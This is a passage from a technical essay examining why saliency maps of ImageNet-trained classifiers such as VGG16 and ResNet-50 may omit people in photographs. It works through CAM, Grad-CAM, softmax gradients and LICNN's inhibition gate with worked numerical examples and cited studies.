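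In another experiment, which is closer to this problem, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single layer could compute an easy feature from half of the string, while a difficult feature required combining the digits of the other half nonlinearly. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it had no relation to the label, but they could read the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it. The individual digits behind the difficult feature remained about 80% readable. If people are like the difficult feature, a network with no use for them could still represent skin, hair and clothing without combining these into a person.

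Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, separates what a loss requires the features to contain from what they contain anyway. To pick the most probable class, the features only need to identify that class. Cross-entropy requires more, because it is lowest only when the probability of every class is right. To reach that minimum, the features can leave out only information that changes none of the probabilities. If a person's presence makes "rugby ball" even slightly more likely, features without that information cannot reach the lowest possible loss.

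Sevetlidis then tested how much information real networks keep that their labels don't require. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were trained to classify animals and plants into 40 biological families. Linear probes on their features then identified the species, out of 277, with 42.9% accuracy when there were 512 features and 31.5% when the features were compressed to 64. Probes scored 46.2% on the ImageNet network before the family training and 4.9% on a random network. With 512 features, training on the coarse labels thus removed little of the finer information. But most of that information probably came from the ImageNet training, so the experiment is better evidence that networks keep unneeded information than that they learn it.

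### How much the last layers discard

The other half of the view is that a network may detect people in its middle layers but discard that information in later layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses and tested linear probes on eight other datasets. They also measured class separation, which is one minus the ratio of the average distance between pictures of the same class to the average distance between all pictures. At a value of 1, the features of every husky picture would point in the same direction, whatever else the picture showed.

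| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Car models | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 55.0% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 39.9% |

The last three columns give the accuracy of the probes on new tasks. Losses that separated the classes more tended to give worse accuracy on these tasks (a rank correlation of −0.93), while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The networks differed only in about the last third of their layers. This supports the idea that late layers discard differences the labels do not need, but networks trained with the usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, discarded the least.

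Some networks also seem to learn such differences and then lose them. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) found that networks trained with a loss that pulls pictures of the same class together learned features of subclasses early in training and later unlearned them. Kornblith and colleagues, however, saw class separation peak early and then fall in networks trained with softmax cross-entropy.

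Small datasets make the late layers look worse than they are in ordinary ImageNet networks. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. From a certain layer onwards, their features became less useful for recognising other classes. With more training classes, this drop began at a later layer. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing 64 networks, most of them trained on 100 ImageNet classes, in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*. In 39 of them, the features just before the output gave less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy on new datasets. More classes, larger pictures, and random cropping and flipping during training all reduced this drop in accuracy.

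Harun and colleagues found no such drop in widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, except in ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 for their reconstructions, so the missing regions may be partly a peculiarity of that network. However, the measure compares a network's last layers with its best layer, so it cannot detect when every layer has failed to learn something.

A later study, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), found a sharp change within one network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The average error on eight other datasets was 41.9% with features from the network's main part and 66.4% with features from its final part, where pictures of the same class lie much closer together. On the network's own classes, the final part had a lower error, 12.6% against 15.5%.

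These datasets mostly show one main subject per picture, unlike a photograph of a woman beside a husky. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) studied how vision transformers represent scenes with several objects, such as a cat or dog with a chair or couch. These models compute features for each patch of the picture and a separate summary of the whole. In a transformer trained to classify images, the summary represented the less important objects poorly, but the patches covering those objects still identified them. Most of the other models they tested, including some trained without class labels, also had summaries that missed background objects. A network can therefore lose an object from its summary of a scene while still representing it in the patches where it appears, which is where a saliency map would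 have to show it.

### Unlabelled objects in detectors

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, receive a much more direct signal than classifiers to ignore what nobody labelled. During training, a typical detector proposes many boxes and learns to classify each as an object or background. A box counts as background if it does not overlap enough with an annotated one. If a person in the picture has no annotation, the detector learns to classify even a perfect box around that person as background.

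*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) measures the effect of this. The researchers trained Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, on COCO photographs with annotations for only 20 of the dataset's 80 categories. Its average recall on the other 60 was 10.9%. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over several standards for how well a box must fit. Recall rose to 18.0% when the researchers took background examples mostly from inside the annotated boxes, where unlabelled objects are rare.

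Their full method, LDET, reached 30.8%. It enlarges a small patch of the photograph to fill the frame and pastes the annotated objects onto it, so the new background is unlikely to contain any object. The detector learns to locate objects from these artificial pictures and to outline them from the real ones. It had no extra annotations, so much of the earlier failure came from training the network to treat unlabelled objects as background. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (Singh, Jones and colleagues, 2025) still trains the detector on examples of background, but takes them only from regions that carry little information.

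An image classifier does not have to reject boxes, and it usually has no background class. The label "husky" applies to the whole photograph, and the cross-entropy derivative contains only errors in the class probabilities. Training penalizes a response to a bystander only if it raises the score of a wrong class. Suppose the network gives "baseball player" a probability of 0.2 for a husky picture, partly because a person unit responds with 3. The derivative for the weight from that unit to "baseball player" is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so training lowers the weight. Training also pushes down the unit's response to this picture, but only until the weight reaches zero. In a detector, reducing such weights is not enough, because the detector must also predict whether each box contains an object. Poor recall in detectors is therefore weak evidence that classifiers lose unlabelled objects too.

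### Other missing categories

The gradient argument applies to any category missing from the list, not only people, and it predicts the greatest loss for categories that share few patterns with the listed classes. The detector's results for individual categories roughly fit this prediction. Mask R-CNN, whose 20 training categories included dogs, horses and cows, had a recall of 78.6% for bears and 28.6% for elephants, but only 0.4% for carrots and ties. Size probably explains part of the gap, since carrots and ties are small. LDET raised recall to 67.2% for elephants but only to 1.9% for ties, so treating unlabelled objects as background was a large part of the problem for elephants and at most a small part for ties.

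If only resemblance to the labelled classes mattered, a network trained on ImageNet-1k should represent people poorly, because so few of the dataset's classes are of people. But the gradient argument also assumes that the missing category is unrelated to the labels, which is less true of people than of most things. People appear more often with some labelled objects than with others. For example, a photo of a rugby ball is more likely to include a person than a photo of a bird's nest. With such a link, the steps in the husky and sofa example would no longer cancel, and training could produce units that respond to people, as it can for any object that helps to predict a label.

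## The view that the map rightly leaves out what no class score uses

Even if training produced a unit that responds to every person, a saliency map could still leave people out, and arguably should. A map for "golden retriever" shows what raised the score for "golden retriever". A person who did not raise that score does not belong on the map, however strongly some unit responds to them. On this view, leaving the person out is not an error in either the network or the map.

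For a figure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph that shows people's faces and a dog. At each position they recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class and the activity of one unit in the last convolutional layer, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. That unit responded to the faces, but the probability dropped when the square covered the dog. The class score depends on many units, and the most active one evidently had little effect on it. This single example shows only that a unit can respond strongly to people and have little influence on the class score.

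### A golden retriever and a person on the grass

A small calculation with CAM, which multiplies each unit's response at a position by the unit's weight for the class and adds up the products, shows how this can happen. Take a network with three units, for fur, people and grass, whose weights for "golden retriever" are 2.0, 0.05 and 0.3. Where the dog is, the fur unit responds with 5 and the grass unit with 1. Where the person is, the person unit responds with 8 and the grass unit with 1. The values of the map are then:

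$$M(\text{dog}) = 2.0\times 5 + 0.3\times 1 = 10.3$$

$$M(\text{person}) = 0.05\times 8 + 0.3\times 1 = 0.7$$

The person unit has the strongest response in the picture, but the map's value at the person is about 7% of its peak, and almost half of that comes from the grass. The person would be nearly invisible on a heat map. A box drawn from the map would also miss the person, since Zhou and colleagues keep only positions above 20% of the peak and Selvaraju and colleagues keep only those above 15%.

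Now suppose that people appear more often with other classes, and training has pushed the person unit's weight for "golden retriever" down to −0.5. The value at the person becomes −4.0 + 0.3 = −3.7. The person now lowers the score a fair amount, but Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so its map is blank at that spot.

Finally, add a class "person" that gives the person unit a weight of 2.0 and the other two units a weight of 0. No unit responds any differently, but the map for the new class has its peak at the person:

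| Map | Value at the dog | Value at the person |
|---|---|---|
| "Golden retriever", person weight 0.05 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| "Golden retriever", person weight −0.5 | 10.3 | −3.7 (0 after clipping) |
| "Person", person weight 2.0 | 0 | 16 |

Grad-CAM can show the person even without a new class. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients, so that the map marks whatever counts against the class. With the weight of −0.5, the dog's value would become −10.3, which would be clipped to zero, and the person's would become 3.7, the highest on the map.

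Two of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples fit the calculation. In one, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and both animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the dog and the cat. A map can therefore find an object even when the network gives its class almost no probability, but the object does need a class. The other example comes from a network that writes captions. The map for one caption marks a pizza and a man but not the woman nearby. This network did have words for people, and its map for another picture marked everyone in it. The first map left the woman out because it was for a caption that did not mention her.

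### Why five classes do not add up to a person

LICNN's top-5 map has the same problem, because it draws on five listed classes instead of one, and none of them is a class for people. Adding CAM maps gives the same result as adding the classes' weights first and making one map from the totals. If the five highest-scoring classes are all dog breeds with the weights above, the summed map has a value of 51.5 at the dog and 3.5 at the person, so the person's value is still 7% of the dog's.

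Summing makes the person more visible only if one of the five classes uses the person unit. Suppose the fifth class is "sunglasses" instead of a dog breed, with a weight of 0.5 for the person unit and 0 for the others. The sum is then 41.2 at the dog and 6.8 at the person, or about 17% of the peak. The person is now faintly visible, but as evidence for sunglasses. Someone without sunglasses or anything else on the list might not become more visible.

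Adding the maps of all 1,000 classes would not work either, for a reason that follows from the cross-entropy derivative. For any one unit, the training steps for the different classes are proportional to $P_c - t_c$, the predicted probability minus the target. Both the probabilities and the targets sum to one over all classes, so the steps sum to zero:

$$\sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = F_k\sum_c (P_c - t_c) = 0$$

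With ordinary gradient descent, then, only weight decay changes the total of a unit's weights across all classes, by shrinking it. The total otherwise comes from the random initial weights. This also weakens the case for repairing Cabannes and colleagues' proposal by summing the scores before softmax, because the gradient in the last layer would depend on these totals, which contain nothing learned about people or anything else.

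### Masks that change with the chosen class

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, built the dependence on a class into the method itself. They trained a second network that receives a picture and the name of a class and produces a mask, which marks the part of the picture that matters for that class. During training, the second network tries to make the following quantity small:

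$$L(M) = \lambda_1 TV(M) + \lambda_2 AV(M) - \log f_c(X_{\text{keep}}) + \lambda_3 f_c(X_{\text{remove}})^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $M$ is the mask and $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. $X_{\text{keep}}$ is the picture with everything outside the mask replaced by blur or noisy colour, and $X_{\text{remove}}$ is the picture with the masked part replaced instead. $TV$ penalises ragged masks, $AV$ penalises large ones, and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. A good mask is small, lets the classifier recognise the class from the masked part alone, and leaves it unable to do so from the rest. Including a bystander makes the mask larger and so increases the size penalty, which can be offset only if the bystander helps the classifier recognise the class.

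Dabkowski and Gal's masks change with the class requested. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the mask for "Egyptian cat" covers the cat and the mask for "beagle" covers the dog. In another picture, the mask for "desk" leaves out a cat because, they say, the cat does not contribute to that class. When they asked for "Irish setter" in a picture without one, no mask appeared, and the same happened with "street sign". The masks for "ski" and "bearskin" cover more than the object, apparently because the classifier needs supporting evidence to recognise it.

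This is an early and clear demonstration that a map can depend on the class, but the blank masks are weaker evidence than they look. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct label during training, the second network learned to ignore the class name and always mask the dominant object. They fixed this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and, in those cases, penalising only the size of the mask, which made an empty mask the best one for an absent class. The second network therefore learned to leave the mask blank because of how it was trained, and its blank masks do not show that saliency maps in general are blank when a class is absent.

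Maps from some methods often include regions that no class score uses. Selvaraju and colleagues tested maps for a network's five highest-scoring classes. They also counted a map as a success if it was weak enough to reject a class that was not in the picture. They found that Grad-CAM succeeded 70.6% of the time and a version of Excitation Backprop 60.3%, and noted that the latter marked arbitrary regions for absent classes.

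The problem is worse in models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP. These have no fixed label set, so a user can ask for a map for "person". But Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, found that such maps often mark a prominent object when the text names something else. In a picture of a horse and a dog, maps for "sheep" marked the animals that were there. Averaged over nine combinations of model and method, the maps scored 48.2 out of 100 for matching the pictured object's outline when the text named that object, and 40.1 when the text named something absent.

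Their explanation also applies to CAM. The model represents each text as a list of numbers, a vector, and the map is approximately linear in that vector. If two vectors of length 1 have an angle $\theta_{AB}$ between them, the map for text $B$ contains a copy of the map for text $A$:

$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\,V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

The last term is the map for the part of $B$'s vector that is unrelated to $A$. Among the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average cosine between two names was 0.59 and the smallest was 0.10, so every pair overlaps to some degree. A CAM map is also linear in the class's weights. In the worked example, so little of the person appears in the dog's map because the cosine between the weights for "golden retriever" and "person" is only about 0.02. If a real classifier's weights overlapped more, the dog's map would show more of the person, even if the classifier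 had no class for people.

### How far real maps depend on the class

The argument for leaving the person out works only if maps change with the class, and Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found that many barely do. For each picture that a network had classified correctly, they made one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, then measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. With networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt and passed only on DenseNet-201. It failed on DenseNet-201 too when Williamson and colleagues used the network's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolution.

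The similarity between maps for the two most probable classes is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because those classes are often close relatives. Two breeds of retriever should have similar maps because the same fur raises both scores. Comparing unrelated classes is a better test of whether the class affects the map at all. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared VGG16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. For Grad-CAM and for gradient maps that add up the colour channels, the two maps were negatively correlated, so places high in one tended to be low in the other. The paper also cites earlier work in which plain gradient maps for different classes looked the same. The argument from class weights therefore fits CAM and Grad-CAM well, but it is a much poorer fit for the kind of gradient map in which Cabannes and colleagues missed the child.

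Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, makes the dependence stronger. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes whatever it shares with the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. On ResNet-50, blanking out the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much with CASE (by 0.141) as with Grad-CAM (0.136). However, CASE could make people harder to find, because if a person raises the scores of several similar classes equally, CASE removes that contribution.

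### "Where the network looks"

The objection to this view is that people do not use saliency maps as answers about one class. Dabkowski and Gal introduce a saliency map as a summary of "where the classifier 'looks' to make its prediction". A reader who remembers only the first half of that phrase will conclude that the network did not see a person the map leaves out. Marcinek came close to this by writing that the networks ignore people. The mistake could matter for self-driving cars, which the paper's introduction gives as a motivation because they must recognise pedestrians. An engineer who took a map for "traffic light" as a record of everything the network had detected could wrongly decide that the network could not detect pedestrians.

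Defenders of the maps can reply that the fault is in how people read them. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this reply more precise by sorting maps according to the question they answer. "Why husky?" asks for evidence for one class, while "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" asks what separates two. Either question can also be about a group of classes, as in "Why dog?". Fur texture might be part of the answer to one of these questions but not another. Elisha and colleagues argue that users may misread a map if they aren't told which question it answers.

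Their scheme also shows that an ImageNet-1k classifier is of little use for asking about people. "Why dog?" can be answered using all the dog breeds, but "Why person?" could be answered using only the three classes of people, and the classifier probably recognizes those by air tanks and baseball bats as well as by the people themselves.

Users cannot be expected to tell from a saliency map alone which class it explains. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map was for. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of the team's Grad-CAM method, and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. If people often cannot tell whether a map is for the cat or the dog, they can hardly be blamed for not realising that it could not be for the person when the classifier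 has no class for people.

A study of a different kind of explanation suggests that the explanation and its reader share the blame for a misreading. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system's credit-card limit decisions. The participants mostly understood what an explanation stated. When they wanted to know something it did not contain, they often made up an answer from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked, without noticing. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because reading them correctly depends on details they do not show.

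Giving the participants more explanations did not reliably correct the mistakes. In a second study with 316 people, a chatbot helped by telling them what the explanation could not show and why, then supplying one that could answer their question. The explanations were charts about loan applicants rather than heat maps. If the result carries over to heat maps, putting a second class's map next to the first would not be enough, and users would need to be told that the classifier has no class for people.

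The reply does not work for LICNN, however, because a user who expects its top-5 map to include a person in the foreground is relying on what Cao and colleagues say about unlabelled objects.

### What the maps can be taken to show

The claim that the person "did not raise the score" also needs care because it is causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists interpretations of attribution scores that appear in published papers but that no standard method supports without strong further assumptions. One is that a feature caused the prediction. Another is that a feature with a higher score matters more for the underlying phenomenon, which would treat a faint patch in a heat map as evidence about the scene itself.

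CAM's 0.7 at the person is an exact share of a sum, but it is not the amount by which the score would fall if the person were absent. Something else would fill that part of the picture, and other units would respond to it. Dabkowski and Gal had the same problem when they removed parts of pictures. They point out that painting a region green may add evidence for grass and so raise the score of any class that often appears with grass.

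The view also assumes that a map leaves out what the score does not use, but Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that this is often false. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, and their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance) when it stopped being informative.

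The maps hardly reflected this difference. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue or an equally common but useless one explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, gave similar results.

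This evidence suggests that a person who stands out from the background could appear in a map even if no class score used them, so class weights alone may not explain why a person is missing. But Clark and colleagues did not test CAM, Grad-CAM or LICNN, and they ignored whether importance was positive or negative. Their watermark was also bright. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high values, three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, though one of the three did so only for networks that had seen watermarks in training. A person in a dark coat might therefore not gain importance in a map as a white watermark does.

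In LICNN, class weights do not affect the brightness of a position that survives the inhibition, because the map adds up the responses of all units there. With the responses from the worked example, a surviving position on the person would have a brightness of 8 + 1 = 9, and one on the dog only 5 + 1 = 6. So if VGG16 has units that respond strongly to people, the person must be missing from Marcinek's map because the inhibition removed most of the positions where those units responded.

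## The view that the map-making procedure loses the person

Even if a network responds strongly to a person, the procedure that turns its responses into a map may remove the person. A map made from the same network by a different procedure would then show the person, and the missing label would be at most part of the cause. A direct test would keep the network and the picture fixed and change one step of the procedure at a time. Marcinek did not do this, but the steps are simple enough to work out how each could affect whether a person appears in the map.

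### Cropping, class choice and clipping

Marcinek shrinks a large picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to 224 by 224. A photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2 becomes 384 by 256 pixels, and the crop keeps only 51% of it, so a person near the edge may be cropped out. That could cause misses in some pictures, but it cannot explain why a map misses a person who is inside the crop.

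Choosing five classes then limits which evidence the map can use. The results of Williamson and colleagues suggest that the five maps may also largely overlap.

Clipping matters most in Grad-CAM, which adds the contributions at each position before clipping. In the golden retriever example with a person weight of −0.5, the contributions at the person's position were −4.0 and 0.3, and clipping turned their total of −3.7 into 0. Some later methods clip each contribution before adding. They would turn the −4.0 into 0 and keep the 0.3 from the grass, so the person's position would be faintly visible.

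Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues for clipping negative values after summing, because only the total measures how much a position contributes to the class score. Clipping earlier discards evidence against the class, so the class's map can still show unrelated objects. Seeing an extra object in such a map therefore reveals little about the class.

LICNN's inhibition is always positive, so it deletes any position whose value is negative, even without a separate clipping step. Negative values should be rare, because each position's value is the largest derivative among hundreds of units. A person unit that counts against the class does not make the value negative if another unit at the same position counts towards the class.

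### How the gate deletes a weak response

Where no neighbour is stronger, a position's value must exceed an inhibition of $0.1\,e^{-\bar{x}}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the surrounding 7-by-7 square. The inhibition is close to 0.1 almost everywhere, so the gate works much like a fixed threshold. Cao and colleagues first rescale the values to make their squares sum to one, so a strong object anywhere in the picture lowers the values everywhere else.

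Suppose a 14-by-14 layer has a value of 0.22 at each of 16 positions on a dog, 0.06 at each of 49 positions on a person, and about 0.02 elsewhere. The squares sum to roughly one. In the middle of each figure, the gate compares:

$$\text{dog: } 0.22 > 0.1\,e^{-0.085} \approx 0.092 \qquad \text{person: } 0.06 < 0.1\,e^{-0.06} \approx 0.094$$

The procedure keeps the dog in the map and removes the person, although the person's values add up to 2.9 and the dog's to 3.5. The person is lost only because the dog is present. If background replaced the dog and the person's derivatives stayed the same, rescaling would raise the person's values to about 0.124, the inhibition would fall to about 0.088, and the person would stay in the map.

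The formula blocks an even larger share of positions in large layers. If the squared values sum to one, at most 133 positions can pass the gate, whatever the layer's size, and VGG16's first layers have 50,176. Cao and colleagues' published maps preserve the shapes of whole objects, so their program may have scaled the values differently from the printed formula.

Marcinek noticed the same tendency in the picture of a golden retriever and a taxi. The inhibition seemed to keep tight clusters of strong signals and weaken or suppress diffuse ones, such as the taxi's. A person could disappear in the same way if their clothes, limbs and face each give a moderate response. But the gate cannot explain why the child is missing from Cabannes and colleagues' gradient map.

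### Maps computed after softmax

Marcinek starts the backward pass from the softmax probabilities. Cao and colleagues do not say whether they used these or the scores before softmax. The choice changes the map because each probability depends on every class score.

Write $Z$ for the sum of all the exponentials, so that $P_c = e^{S_c}/Z$. A change in the class's own score affects both the numerator and $Z$, and the quotient rule gives $P_c - P_c^2$. A change in another score $S_j$ affects only $Z$ and gives $-P_cP_j$. One formula covers both cases:

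$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_j} = P_c\,(\mathbf{1}[c=j] - P_j)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c=j]$ is 1 when the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the derivatives of the first probability with respect to the three scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18 and −0.6 × 0.1 = −0.06. They sum to zero. For the response $x$ of any unit, the chain rule then gives:

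$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

After softmax, the map depends on how much more the unit raises this class's score than it raises the probability-weighted average of all the scores. If a person unit raises all three scores at a rate of 1, the derivative of the first class's output with respect to that unit is 1 before softmax and 0.24 − 0.18 − 0.06 = 0 after it. If the rates are 0.5, 1 and 0, the derivative changes from 0.5 to −0.06, so the unit now counts as evidence against the first class.

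Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, treat this as an argument for using probabilities. A unit that raises every score equally doesn't change the probabilities, and two networks with identical probabilities can have very different pre-softmax gradients. By that standard, the map should leave out a person who affects all class scores equally, which is a drawback for someone who wants a map of salient objects.

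For Grad-CAM before clipping, Cai proves that the map after softmax is a weighted sum of differences between the maps before softmax:

$$M_c^{\text{after}} = P_c\sum_{k\neq c}P_k\,(M_c - M_k)$$

Anything the classes' maps have in common cancels out. In one of Cai's examples, the "tiger cat" map also marked a boxer dog before softmax but not after. The formula probably explains why Marcinek's maps looked more focused on their class after softmax, since LICNN also starts from these gradients. A person who appears faintly in the maps of several classes would tend to disappear from the maps after softmax.

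The map can also vanish when one probability is close to 1. Cai gives the example of a network that identified an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with near certainty, but whose map, computed after softmax, failed to mark the animal. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that CAM-type methods gave better results with probabilities, while gradient methods gave better localisation with the scores before softmax.

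### Differences between the two implementations

The original and the reproduction differ in several other ways that could affect a weak response:

| Step | Cao and colleagues | Marcinek |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the VGG16 weights | Caffe's model collection | PyTorch's library |
| Start of the backward pass | Not stated | After softmax |
| Rescaled before the gate | The largest derivatives | The inhibition values |
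| Refinement of the top-5 map | Yes | None described |

Caffe and PyTorch are software libraries for neural networks. Their VGG16 weights may come from different training runs, in which case the units may differ somewhat even though the design is the same.

The rescaling could matter more. Cao and colleagues rescale the derivatives, which cancels any factor common to all of them, including the $P_c$ that softmax introduces. Marcinek describes rescaling the inhibition instead and leaving the derivatives as they are. If the inhibition is about equal everywhere in a 14-by-14 layer, each rescaled value is 1/14, or 0.07. A derivative of 0.5 before softmax would exceed that and pass the gate. For a class with a probability of 0.01, the same derivative after softmax is at most about 0.005 if the unit affects no other class, so the gate deletes it.

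If the program follows this description, low-ranked classes lose most of their positions. Those may be the classes through which a person could appear in the map, such as "sunglasses" ranked fifth behind four dog breeds. Marcinek published the code, so anyone could check this by rescaling the derivatives instead and rerunning the example.

The refinement step is a less likely cause. On ECSSD, it raised the original method's maximum F-measure by 0.026 and lowered the mean absolute error from 0.180 to 0.129. The step starts from the top-5 map, so it may complete a person who is partly marked there, but it has little information for recovering a person who is missing from it.

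### What the randomisation test leaves open

LICNN passed the test with randomised weights, which Marcinek ran on a picture of a junco, a small bird. Marcinek compared the maps by the rank order of their pixels and the directions of their edges, and also randomised layers one at a time.

An incomplete map can pass this test too. Suppose someone erases the left half of every map produced by a method that passes. The right half still changes when the weights do, so the method can still pass, even though it now misses every person on the left. A gate that always deletes weak responses would go undetected for the same reason.

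The weight-randomisation test also does not distinguish well between methods. In *READ* (2026), which compares attribution methods for video classifiers, randomising the weights substantially changed the maps from every method. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tests more directly whether maps are complete, using datasets built from logical rules so that the information needed for each answer is known. Every method it tested missed some of that information.

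### Maps made without choosing a class

Different saliency methods applied to the same network can show different amounts of the surroundings. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compares several methods on ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. Its own method kept most of the importance inside the labelled object, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, spread it into the background. A person beside the object might therefore appear in one map and not in another, but a diffuse map could just as easily mark an empty wall.

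Maps that use no class are a better test, because they depend on neither the choice of class nor its weights. The simplest adds up the responses of all units in the last convolutional layer at each position and keeps the positions where the sum is above average. LICNN also sums responses, but only after its class-based gate has deleted some positions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming*, applied the plain sum to an ImageNet-trained VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. In one picture from PASCAL VOC, the map marked a bicycle, a person and a guideboard. In another, labelled "dining table", it marked a person.

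These examples are the clearest support for the view that the procedure matters, because an ImageNet classifier's maps highlighted people once the class was removed from the procedure. But the sum was poor at locating people. On PASCAL VOC 2007, it produced an accurate box around a person in only 7.7% of the pictures that contained one, compared with 49.8% for dogs. The low figure is partly due to the scoring, since one box around a cyclist and a bicycle may fit neither well enough, even if the map marks both.

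Wei and colleagues' method compares many pictures of the same category and finds the combination of units that varies most across them, known as the first principal component. It located people in 7.2% of pictures, but averaged 69.1% on six categories missing from ImageNet-1k, including rhinos, raccoons and wheelchairs. A class-free method can therefore find an object even when the training labels do not name it. Many of the wheelchair pictures also contained people, and the method marked the wheelchair and not the people.

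*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) applies the same idea to one picture at a time. It maps the first principal component of the last layer's responses, without gradients or class scores. On ImageNet with VGG16, its localisation error was 47.7%, against 56.5% for Grad-CAM. That comparison covers labelled objects, with no separate result for people. One component may also miss a second object, because in the paper's examples the first and second components marked different categories. A person beside a more prominent dog might appear only in the second component.

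*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) points out that Eigen-CAM does not reflect what contributed to the class prediction. Every class-free map has this limitation. It may show a person whom Grad-CAM leaves out, but a user cannot learn from it whether that person influenced the answer "husky". *What Pixels Are Enough?* shows the trade-off within a single procedure, which can look for the pixels that preserve either one class's probability or the network's overall representation of the picture. The paper's averages for the representation option cover only four pictures, too few to determine how it handles people.

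Figueroa-Flores and colleagues let training decide what a class-free map should show. They kept the ImageNet classifier frozen while training their added branch, whose four convolutional layers output a single map $S$. The map strengthens the classifier's intermediate responses $R$ wherever $S$ is high:

$$\hat{R} = R\cdot S + R$$

The branch predicted where people looked with a score of 0.782 on Toronto, a set of 120 photographs, and 0.723 on MIT1003 (0.5 is chance). Adding a blurred spot at the centre of every map raised these scores to 0.813 and 0.810, because viewers tend to look at the centre. On a version of the measure that gives little credit for guessing the centre, the branch scored 0.552 on MIT1003, against 0.773 for DeepGaze II, a network trained on gaze data. The branch therefore predicted only a little of what drew viewers to particular places in a picture, and these scores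 do not measure how often it marked people.

A class-free map can do better without added training. *DeepRare* (Kong, Mancas and colleagues, 2021) scores each position by how unusual a unit's response there is within the picture. The score is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share of positions with a similar response. If a unit responds strongly at only 4 of 196 positions, those positions score 3.9, while 150 positions where it does not respond score 0.3. The method combines these scores across units and layers, which favours a small but distinctive response that LICNN's gate might delete.

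Maps from the later layers of VGG16, trained on ImageNet, highlighted a person and some large lettering in a picture with posters on a wall. The rarity map's correlation with viewers' gaze was 0.49 on MIT1003 and 0.58 on OSIE, another set of photographs. Kong and colleagues raised each figure by 0.01 by giving extra weight to one VGG16 unit that earlier work had found to respond to large faces. Adding separate information about things that attract viewers, such as faces and text, raised the OSIE figure to 0.66, so the rarity map had still given them too little weight.

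## Do networks trained without a person label still detect people?

Wei and colleagues' class-free maps sometimes marked people, which suggests that ImageNet networks respond to people. But such a map adds up the activations of hundreds of units, and a person might stand out only because the network responds to the edges of a coat. Other researchers have tested more directly whether networks learn to detect people, by examining single units or by training new classifiers on a network's features.

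### A face unit in an ImageNet network

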